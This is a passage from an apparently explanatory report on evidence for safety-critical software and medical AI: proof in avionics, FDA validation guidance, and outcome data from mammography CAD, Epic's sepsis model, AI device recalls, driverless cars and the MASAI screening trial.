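Engineers must also show that the proof method is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property true. Such an error would be dangerous, whereas failing to prove a true property is only inconvenient. Most of these proofs concern the source code that programmers write, so engineers must then show that the property still holds after a compiler has translated the code for the aircraft's computer.

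A proof's assumptions are perhaps its most serious weakness. A valid proof that Ariane 5's software was safe at the speeds Ariane 4 reached would not have prevented the rocket from breaking up. Airbus also did not replace every test with proof. Its engineers wrote the high-level requirements in ordinary language, which a proof tool cannot use, so they still relied on tests to check the integrated software, including its timing and use of the hardware.

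Military Embedded Systems reports that in 2002, before DO-333 came out, Airbus used proof on the A380 in place of some unit tests, which check individual functions. Airbus had to agree on this with the certification authorities as an alternative way to comply. The nine-year wait for DO-178C therefore meant extra negotiation for Airbus, a large company, and may have discouraged smaller firms that could not afford to negotiate.

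Moy and Ledinot, who worked for a tool supplier and for the aircraft maker Dassault, say that proof took less effort than testing at Airbus, especially when engineers had to repeat checks during maintenance. Dassault could not make the same comparison because its experiments used proof to strengthen an analysis that engineers had previously done by hand.

The case for moving slowly was stronger in aviation than in many fields because verification already had such a good record there. A new method could improve safety only a little, and a bad one could reduce it a lot. But Moy and Ledinot report that companies could spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work, and many engineers doubted that testing would keep up with more complex software.

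Permission also did not lead automatically to use, and a regulator that accepts a new method may still have to teach people how to use it. NASA expected companies and regulators to need more guidance than DO-333 provided, so it commissioned worked examples for them in 2012, according to its page *DO-333 Case Studies*.

### Paperwork for factory software

US medical device makers must validate the software they use in production and quality management, such as a program that controls a steriliser or one that records which employees have completed their training. This requirement is separate from the checks on software inside the device.

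Documentation can easily exceed what the risk calls for. Inspectors are more likely to object to a missing record than to an unnecessary one, so a cautious company has reason to write a detailed script for every test and keep proof of every step, even for the training records. Updating the software then means repeating much of this work, so the company may put off a useful update.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out a different approach in a draft in September 2022, completed it on 24 September 2025, and replaced that version on 3 February 2026, the day after new quality management rules took effect. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) supersedes one section of the agency's 2002 general guidance on software validation. It applies to devices, although the FDA consulted its drug centre. Drug makers have similar validation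 duties, but they cannot assume that every recommendation applies to them.

Under the new guidance, a manufacturer identifies what the software is for, then considers how a failure could affect the quality or safety of the device. It chooses checks to match that risk and keeps a suitable record. For the steriliser, it might test each temperature limit with a written script and an expected result. For the training records, an experienced user might explore the program without a script and note any problems. The manufacturer can also rely on checks by the software's supplier.

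The FDA still requires validation but has changed how much evidence it expects. It calls this approach "least-burdensome", meaning that validation should take no more work than the risk requires. The same approach covers AI tools used in production, though a company would still have to decide what harm a wrong output could do.

That decision is a weak point because engineers who underestimate the consequences of a failure may apply checks that are too lenient, as the 737 MAX showed. A mistake in factory software can also affect every device that comes off the line. Strict checks are worth keeping where this could happen, but there is little reason to apply them to every spreadsheet.

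The new guidance may not reduce paperwork as much as the FDA hopes, because it is not binding and a company that fears inspectors can keep its old practices. Craven (2025), in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance*, reports that the FDA added more examples to the final version but did not adopt industry suggestions to align it more closely with similar guidance.

### Measured and asserted costs of delay

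To measure the harm from a delay, someone has to compare the old technology with the new one:

harm from delay = (old failure rate − new failure rate) × use per year × years of delay × harm per failure.

Suppose digital controls reduced serious accidents from two to one per 100,000 reactor-years. A ten-year delay at 100 reactors would then cause an expected 0.01 extra accidents. If digital controls instead increased accidents, the same delay would prevent some. The data for US reactors are too poor to establish even whether digital controls raise or lower the accident rate.

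The financial costs are more plausible but also poorly measured. Hunton and colleagues say that maintenance costs for old controls are rising rapidly. They blame some early plant closures on a combination of market pressure, labour-intensive operation and analogue technology, so it is unclear how much the controls contributed. If coal or gas replaced those plants, the resulting air pollution may have harmed people. Attributing this harm to slow licensing would require evidence that faster approval of digital controls would have kept particular reactors open.

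The FDA says it believes its approach to device manufacturing will promote innovation and patients' access to high-quality devices. That expectation is reasonable, but it is not a measurement of how much the old paperwork harmed patients. Researchers could measure this by comparing how quickly similar factories fixed known problems before and after changing their validation methods, and by checking whether defects increased.

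Waiting may still have caused harm, but since none has been measured, companies should not treat every month of review as a month of lost safety benefits. Fast adoption can also disappoint, as it did with computer-aided mammography.

Waiting is more valuable if people use the time to learn about the new technology, which the US nuclear industry often did not do. Liu and colleagues found 636 potential digital failures in an industry database covering 1997 to 2023. The cause was unknown for 88.5% of those involving hardware and 61.2% of those involving software. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026, recommends considering whether to add digital failures to the agency's main reliability data systems. If the industry had recorded causes and operating hours consistently from the start, the NRC might now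 have a better basis for deciding which of its precautions to relax.

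## Records of AI systems in use in clinics and on roads

Unlike the nuclear industry, some hospitals and car companies have used software on patients and public roads with little prior proof of how it would perform there. Their experience tests whether monitoring after release can replace checks before it.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Radiologists were using software to read mammograms long before today's AI. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious spots on the image, and the radiologist decides whether each mark matters. The FDA approved it in 1998, after studies in which it marked cancers on selected sets of mammograms.

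*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes how computer-aided detection software spread. In 2001, US radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, increased its payment for using the software. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Evidence of a benefit was still sparse, so the higher payment probably explains much of the growth.

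Disappointing results from ordinary clinics appeared in 2007, including data from seven US facilities that had adopted the software by 2002. At these facilities, specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly clear, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists catch, rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer, so chance could easily explain that rise. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised in NEJM Clinician, found that specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4% and sensitivity did not change.

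Lehman and colleagues looked only at digital mammograms, which 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. They did so because supporters could still argue that radiologists needed time to learn the software, or that it would do better on digital images than on film. The researchers used cancer registries to identify which of the 323,973 women were diagnosed with cancer within a year of screening.

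| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 85.3% (83.6–86.9) | 87.3% (84.5–89.7) |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity among 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The two-point difference in overall sensitivity may be due to chance. The finding of no benefit is firmer, because after adjustment for differences between the women, even the most favourable end of the confidence interval corresponds to a gain of only about one percentage point. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the result.

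Radiologists using the software found more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, at 1.2 per 1,000 mammograms compared with 0.9 without it. These cells may never become dangerous, and the software did not help radiologists find more invasive cancers.

The last row of the table is more worrying because it compares the same radiologists with and without the software, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. At the study's overall cancer rate, the 45,990 mammograms they read without the software would include about 230 cancers, so the gap in sensitivity amounts to roughly 15 missed cancers. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result too.

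The women screened without the software were also more likely to have gone two years or more since their last mammogram (about 37%, compared with 24% of those screened with it). A tumour that has had longer to grow is easier to see, which would make the unaided readings look better. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for this interval, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

False marks may be one reason the software didn't help. Lehman and colleagues work through an optimistic case in which it lets radiologists find 20% more cancers, or about one extra per 1,000 women. To find that one, a radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks, and someone who has dismissed thousands of marks may well dismiss the correct one too. The absence of a mark can also mislead. In an earlier experiment that Lehman and colleagues cite, radiologists were less likely to call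 certain visible abnormalities suspicious if the software had not marked them.

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports more favourable results from a randomised trial of 31,057 women in England. Most of the women had their mammograms read both by a pair of readers and by a single reader using the software. The pairs found 199 of 227 cancers, and the single readers with software found 198. The single readers recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

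If 227 is the number of cancers found by at least one of these methods, each found 28 or 29 that the other missed. The methods would then have benefited partly different patients, even though their totals were nearly identical.

Success in the English trial did not guarantee success in American clinics. The trial tested whether software could replace a second reader, whereas the American studies measured what it added in everyday practice. That difference doesn't fully explain the conflicting results, because if two readers are better than one, the software must have helped the English readers. Perhaps readers in a trial take the software's marks more seriously than radiologists do after years of false alarms. The trial also used film.

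Lehman and colleagues put the cost of computer-aided detection software for mammography at over $400 million a year. In 2017, 19 years after the software was approved, Medicare stopped paying for it separately and included it in the price of a mammogram, according to Radiology Business. In November of that year, MedImaging International's *Computer-Aided Detection Overused in Mammography Screening* reported that use was continuing "unabated".

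The software's effect could have been measured sooner. Researchers estimated in 2007 that they would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with the software, to measure its effect on sensitivity reliably. The United States performs that many screening mammograms in roughly nine days, at about 31 million a year, though researchers would then need another year to see which women develop cancer. Monitoring failed largely because nobody had organised it before the software spread. Medicare could have made its extra payment conditional on clinics taking part in such a comparison.

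### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic, which supplies electronic patient records, released a model to warn hospital staff about patients likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, which regularly gave each patient a risk score from 0 to 100.

Sepsis prediction models are commonly measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic's fact sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction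 Model* (2021), a University of Michigan study of 38,455 hospital stays, found an AUC of 0.63. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and frequently gave false alarms. Epic disputed the Michigan study.

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as a correct prediction. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who objected to Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis because they are a poor guide to when a patient became ill, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. The Michigan team also excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

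This exclusion matters because the original model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2 p.m. The order raises the patient's score at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 5. The higher score would count as almost three hours' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis when it appeared.

Results also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the original model in which AUCs ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83. A hospital would have had to run its own test to know where it fell in this range.

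Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review that development had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results came out, so the study can't have prompted the new version, though it may have influenced it. The new version uses the international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the old and new versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and was better at every site. This time the outside results were at least as good as most of Epic's own, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.86.

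A sepsis model with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms, because most patients don't have sepsis. Of every 1,000 patient encounters that Wong and colleagues analysed at Michigan, about 41 involved sepsis. With the alarm set to catch 60% of these, it would correctly flag about 25 patients and wrongly flag about 163, so only 13% of the flagged patients would have sepsis. At the other three sites the figure was 20% to 26%.

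Even the 60% is generous, because it excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour. Wong and colleagues left them out because the new model is unreliable during that hour if the results of a standard blood test aren't available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If we count them as missed, the alarm would catch only about 42% of cases.

The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients, so each hospital needs to validate the software for itself.

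The improvement also reached patients slowly. In August 2025, three years after the new version came out, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one. Wong and colleagues measured how well the model predicts sepsis but not whether it reduces deaths, and they call for more research on that question. Hospitals had begun using the first version eight years earlier.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

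Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through a pathway called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale but doesn't require a trial on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives the result in its title. If weak evidence lets bad products through, devices with less evidence should have more problems once they are on the market. Two groups of researchers have checked recalls for this pattern.

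Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled by November 2024. Some were recalled more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

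Of the 182 recall events, 79, or 43%, came within a year of the FDA clearing the device. This is a share of recalls, and 96.6% of devices got through their first year without one. The 43% is partly a result of timing, because the FDA cleared more than 200 of these devices in 2023 and 2024, and a device that has been on sale for a year can only have had early recalls. Lee and colleagues say that the share is about double that for all 510(k) devices, but some of that gap may arise because AI products are newer.

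*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43.

| Devices | Number | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information about studies missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

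Devices with a reported clinical study were recalled about two-thirds less often, but the last two rows suggest that hardware may explain the difference. A scanner with AI in it can be recalled for a faulty cable or a cracked handle, while a program on its own can't. Hardware could account for the whole difference if devices that include it are also less likely to have a reported clinical study.

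Hardware could explain recall rates close to those Ren and colleagues found, even if clinical studies had no effect on recalls. Suppose manufacturers recall 12% of devices with hardware and 2% of those without, and that hardware is part of 8% of the devices with a study and 50% of the rest. We would then expect recalls for 2.8% of the devices with a study and 7% of the others. The 8% and 50% are invented, but they give the correct total number of devices with hardware.

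After adjusting for hardware and many other factors, Ren and colleagues found that devices with missing study information had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a reported study (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52). This interval is compatible with no difference or a large one. They still describe the result as an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the true ratio was above 1. A much clearer answer isn't possible with only 43 recalled devices and more than 30 factors to consider.

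A reported clinical study may still lack the details needed to judge its quality. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that clinical studies had been reported for 13 of the 43 recalled devices, but details of the study design were available for only four of those 13.

The size of the manufacturer may matter as well. In Lee and colleagues' data, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. But publicly traded companies may also sell to more hospitals, which gives users more chances to find faults, and they may have more staff to handle complaints.

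### Why a recall is an imperfect sign of harm

In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) explain that a recall is a company's removal or correction of a product that breaks the law the FDA enforces. Companies nearly always recall products voluntarily. A recalled product may stay in use, for example if the company can fix it with a software update.

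Some recalls of AI devices have little to do with AI. One manufacturer recalled a scanner because lubricating grease could leave marks on images of the head. But Chen and colleagues found that software design caused 42% of AI device recalls, compared with 7% of recalls for 510(k) devices in general.

A recall may also prevent harm, if the company acts before anyone is hurt. A company that looks hard for faults will probably issue more recalls, so a high recall rate could be a sign of good monitoring. The FDA's database contained 489 reports of adverse events for 691 AI devices that the agency had cleared by July 2023, of which 458 were malfunctions, 30 were injuries and one was a death.

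The opposite error, taking few reported failures or recalls as evidence that a product works well, is more dangerous. When a radiologist and an AI both miss a tumour, the patient's doctor may never connect the late diagnosis with the software. Recalls also do little to reveal products that work as designed but don't help. Computer-aided detection spread to most American mammography without improving it, and a count of product recalls would not have shown this.

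Reports of problems have a similar weakness when used to predict recalls. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both an American database of adverse events and a European collection of safety notices, but for only 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither. Manufacturers issue the European notices to announce corrective action, so a notice may record the same event as a recall rather than give early warning of it.

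### Driverless cars

In the United States, car companies certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which contain little about driving software. Unlike in Europe, no authority has to approve a model before it goes on sale. States such as California require permits for driverless cars, but no federal regulator has to agree in advance that a car drives as safely as a person. Instead, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes since 2021.

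The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Traffic Injury Prevention, 2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and compared its crash rates with human rates for similar vehicles and roads in the same places.

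The biggest difference was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer in which an airbag went off (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common. Crashes with a suspected serious injury were about 85% less common, though this figure is based on only a few crashes. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common.

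Kusano and colleagues worked for Waymo, which had an interest in the result. But outsiders can check the crashes against the federal reports, and the human figures come from public data. The human benchmark is more open to dispute. Drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing, and a high estimate makes Waymo look better. This matters less for serious crashes, which are harder to leave unreported.

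Insurance claims provide a partly separate check because they depend on who was liable. A comparison by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers.

By the end of September 2025, Waymo had not driven far enough to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three, Waymo would need about 250 million miles without a death to show this. It had driven 127 million, and average human driving would lead to about 1.5 deaths over that distance.

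By the time Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles, at least two people had died in crashes that involved one of them. In both cases someone else had run into the Waymo from behind, so it would be unfair to blame the software. But if we count every death, as the national figure does, two deaths over that distance are compatible with a true rate of 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles. Waymo would need to reach about 525 million miles without a third death to show that it does better than the national average. The right benchmark for slow city streets is probably lower than that average, which would increase the required distance.

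These figures cover enough miles to support a claim about injuries, but not yet one about deaths. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely but doesn't prove it, since a car could be very good at avoiding ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that causes fatal crashes.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A reasonable hazard analysis would have included this case. The safety driver, who was supposed to catch such errors, had been looking at her phone.

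In September 2023, Cruise published a comparison in which its driverless cars had 65% fewer collisions per mile than human drivers. The following month in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. The comparison may have been accurate, but it did not cover how the car would respond to a person trapped underneath it.

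### What observational data can and cannot show

Only the English trial assigned patients or journeys at random, so in the other cases something other than the software might explain the results. This matters less when the difference is large. In Lehman and colleagues' study, radiologists missed 14.7% of cancers with the software and 12.7% without it, and a modest difference between the two groups of women could account for that. At intersections, even at the cautious end of Waymo's confidence interval, human drivers had nearly eight times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars. The benchmark for human drivers would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly eight to account for this, and it's hard to see how it could be.

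Even a large difference is evidence only about the product measured. Waymo's figures don't apply to a competitor's car, and they combine many versions of Waymo's own software. They also come from places and conditions that the company chose, so a move to snowy cities or faster roads would require new evidence.

AI that advises people can also change the data that researchers use to judge it. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order both, making the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case and the alarm as correct. But an alarm that leads to treatment in time to prevent sepsis will look like a false one. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new model arrived, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out either effect.

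Hospitals can avoid much of this by running software silently, with its predictions hidden from staff. This shows how accurate the predictions are, but not whether staff would act on them or whether patients would benefit. Answering those questions usually takes a trial, or at least a staggered introduction in which hospitals start in random order.

Better records would help even without a trial. Researchers can calculate a crash rate for Waymo because the law requires it to report crashes and the company publishes its mileage. The recall studies counted devices without measuring how much each was used, so a program that had read a million scans was treated the same as one that had read a hundred. If manufacturers had to report how often hospitals use each device, a regulator could at least tell whether a product with no recalls is safe or just rarely used.

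## Trials in which AI replaced part of an established check

Unlike crash and recall data, the Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) provides a randomised comparison. In one group, most mammograms had one human reader instead of the two that are standard in European breast screening.

### Why two people read each mammogram

A radiologist who reads hundreds of mostly normal images a week can easily miss a faint tumour, and the second reader is there mainly to catch it. Double reading can also spare healthy women unnecessary tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection* explains that programmes may also need a consensus conference, where radiologists discuss a case before deciding whether to recall the woman.

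*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from the German programme, which found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016 even though two readers checked each mammogram. More careful reading would not have found all the others. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later developed interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 of the women (31%) and nothing suspicious in the other 82.

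Double reading is meant to prevent interval cancers that were visible on the screening mammogram. If removing the second reader does harm, these cancers should become more common, so the MASAI trial used the interval cancer rate as its main outcome.

### What MASAI removed and what it kept

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and only 172 declined to take part. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure. A computer assigned each woman to a group after her X-ray. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group:

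1. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The readers could see the score from the start. On mammograms that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but readers had to look at the whole case before they turned the marks on.
4. If a score was in roughly the top 1%, readers were supposed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
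5. Readers in either group could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

The software gave the top score of 10 to 3,800 mammograms, or 7.2%. It produced no score for another 368, mostly because it failed. Both sets had two readers as usual. About 92% of the women in the AI group therefore had one reader instead of two. Radiologists made every decision to recall, and they recalled only 39% of the women with the very highest scores.

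The remaining reader in the trial was also less independent, because they knew the AI's score before looking at the images. Hernström and colleagues chose this design so that readers would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and look harder at high-risk ones, which makes sense if the score is right. But when the software gives a cancer a low score, there is no second reader, and the remaining one has reason to think there is probably nothing to find.

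### How to show that a method is not much worse

For interval cancers, MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The investigators did not need to show that the new method was better, as trials usually aim to do, because a method that did about as well as double reading with far less work would already be worth having. Finding no difference would not have been enough, since a trial of 200 women would probably have found none either.

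The margin was 20%, meaning the investigators had to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was plausibly no more than 20% higher than in the control group. In the control group, 1.76 women per 1,000 developed an interval cancer, so a 20% increase would mean 2.11 per 1,000, or about one extra case for every 2,800 women screened.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported the result. There were 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. For events this rare, a good approximation to the 95% confidence interval is

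0.88 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)) = 0.65 to 1.18,

which matches the published interval. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior.

MASAI met its target narrowly. With two more interval cancers in the AI group, the upper end would have been 1.21 and the trial would have missed its target, even though the AI group would still have had fewer interval cancers than the control group. By the same formula, if the two methods were equally good and each group had 93 interval cancers on average, a trial like this would pass only about a quarter of the time. MASAI passed because the AI group had somewhat fewer interval cancers, through either real benefit or luck. The 20% limit is also a judgement, and for someone who would tolerate only a 10% increase, the result is inconclusive.

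The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless says that AI reduces interval cancers by 12%. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona who was not an author of the study, calls the reduction clinically relevant. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, 43 compared with 59. The formula above gives an interval of 0.49 to 1.08 for the ratio between the groups, so chance could explain this difference too.

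### More cancers found with less reading

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
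| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The evidence that AI-supported reading finds more cancers at screening is much firmer. The detection rate was 29% higher (confidence interval 9% to 51%), with only seven more false alarms. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338/(338 + 82) for the AI group. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity also rose from 60% to 71.1% among women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are hard to see.

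Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. They probably saved less than 44% of their reading time, because the trial mostly removed second readings of low-risk mammograms, which are likely to be the quickest.

### Were the extra cancers worth finding?

Readers in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards. Because the women were assigned at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of tumours. Most of the other 65 were therefore probably tumours that would have surfaced more than two years later, or never. Finding a tumour that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis. Sensitivity can't show how many of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed, because finding a harmless tumour also raises sensitivity.

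Hernström and colleagues base their answer on the kinds of cancer found. Of the 76, 23 were in situ, meaning not yet invasive. The number of low-grade ductal cases, the most likely to be harmless, did not rise. There were 12 more high-grade cases, which often become invasive, and nine more intermediate-grade cases, which the researchers accept might add to overdiagnosis.

The other 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Both early detection and overdiagnosis would produce this pattern. The AI group had 33 more invasive cancers of grade I, the least aggressive grade. It also had 21 more cancers of subtypes with a poorer prognosis, including 10 more "triple-negative" cancers (16 compared with 6), so at least some of the additional detections are likely to matter to patients.

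The next screening round should help to show whether the AI group's extra tumours were harmless or were dangerous ones caught early. Only if they were dangerous should that group have fewer cancers in the next round, especially large ones. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told ecancer that studies of later rounds and of cost-effectiveness were still needed to make a strong case for widespread use.

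Invasive lobular cancer was an exception, as readers found 31 cases in the AI group and 40 in the control group. The difference may be due to chance, but a smaller Spanish study also found relatively fewer lobular cancers with AI. Lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram and are more likely than most to become interval cancers, so a programme that adopts this method should count them separately.

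### One programme, one product and sixteen readers

The trial took place in one country, with one AI system and one make of X-ray machine. Its authors acknowledge these limits and note that their radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Of the 16 who took part, 11 read more than 5,000 mammograms a year. A radiologist who reads far fewer may depend more on a colleague's second reading.

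Swedish women have a mammogram every 18 to 24 months. In Britain the interval is three years, so a tumour that a single reader misses has longer to grow before the next screening. Swedish radiologists recall only about 2% of women, so the false-alarm results may not hold in countries that recall many more.

The software has also changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7 of a commercial product, apparently the one used in MASAI, with version 2.1 on mammograms from Norway. The share of screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rules, the upgrade would cut the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads from 12.9% to 6.5%. But both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so more than half of those would still have had a single reader.

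Results may also depend on how familiar readers are with the software. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this is why the gain in detection grew from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% overall. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the detection rates for those first women as 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. These rates imply roughly 94 cancers with AI and 58 without among the remaining 26,000 women, a gain of about 60%. Learning alone seems unlikely to explain such a large increase, and chance probably contributed.

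The investigators' recommendations are fairly cautious. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". Lång wants programmes to use only tested tools and to monitor them continuously, because the tools' effect may differ between regions and over time.

### Other ways of placing AI in the reading room

MASAI had no group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with help from AI, so it can't show whether a second reader would still find cancers that one reader and the software both miss. A few studies that gave AI a different role are relevant to this question.

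In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. This let the researchers compare what each combination of readers would have found on the same images. One radiologist plus AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists. All three together also outperformed the two radiologists, which suggests that keeping both and adding AI may be better for patients when a programme has enough staff.

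This paired design allows a comparison on the same tumours, so differences between groups of women can't distort it. But it can't compare interval cancers, because if any reader's suspicion leads to a diagnosis, the patient gets treatment and nobody learns what would have happened without that reader. Hernström and colleagues also note that having only 11 additional cancers limits what anyone can conclude about their type.

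In the Spanish study of 11,998 women, both human readers stayed and had AI support, an arrangement that did not reduce the workload. Cancer detection on ordinary mammograms was 8.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.7 among similar women screened earlier, and the recall rate was 6.6%, compared with 6.2%.

PRAIM, a much larger German study, also added AI to double reading. *PRAIM Studie* reports 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group. For 152,970 women in the AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI-supported viewer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that detection was 18% higher with AI and that recalled women in the AI group were 20% more likely to have cancer. The researchers did not assign women at random, so differences between the groups may account for some of the improvement.

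The panel also cites a non-randomised study in which detection rose by 17% and reading workload fell by 34%. Together, these studies make it likely that AI helps radiologists in several countries find more cancers. Only MASAI provides randomised evidence about interval cancers when one radiologist, instead of two, reads most women's mammograms.

### What screening programmes have decided

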